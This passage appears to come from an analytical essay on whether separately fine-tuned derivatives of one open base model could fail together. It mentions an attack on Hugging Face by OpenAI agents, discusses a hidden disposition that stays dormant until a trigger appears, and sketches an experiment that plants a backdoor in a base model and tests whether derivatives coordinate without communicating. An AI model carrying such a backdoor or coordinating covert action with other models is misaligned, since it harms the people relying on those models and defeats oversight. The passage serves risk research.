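For the 15 parents that Cebrian lists, this gives about 8, so the links are as concentrated as they would be with 8 equally popular bases. The listed shares add up to 100%, so the calculation may leave out less popular parents and overstate the concentration. But four of the 15 are Qwen models, with a combined share of 29%, and they may have flaws in common. Separate makers can also train on the same text or on answers from the same teacher model, in which case flaws in their bases are not independent either.

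Nobody has demonstrated coordinated harmful action by separately owned derivatives of an open base. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents is not an example, because the agents belonged to one company. Defenders of the argument can reply that a hidden disposition would produce no incidents until its trigger appeared. That would explain the lack of evidence, but a harmless base would explain it equally well.

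To test whether shared ancestry makes failures coincide, researchers could plant a backdoor in a base model, give the model to independent teams to fine-tune for their own products, and then show all the derivatives the same trigger in a closed test environment. The number that acted would measure how far a common trigger can make derivatives fail together. To test for common reasoning, the researchers would have to give the base model a goal instead of a trigger and see whether the derivatives chose the same moment to act without communicating. Subliminal learning would complicate a longer test, because derivatives of one base model might also pass traits to each other if developers trained some on others' outputs.
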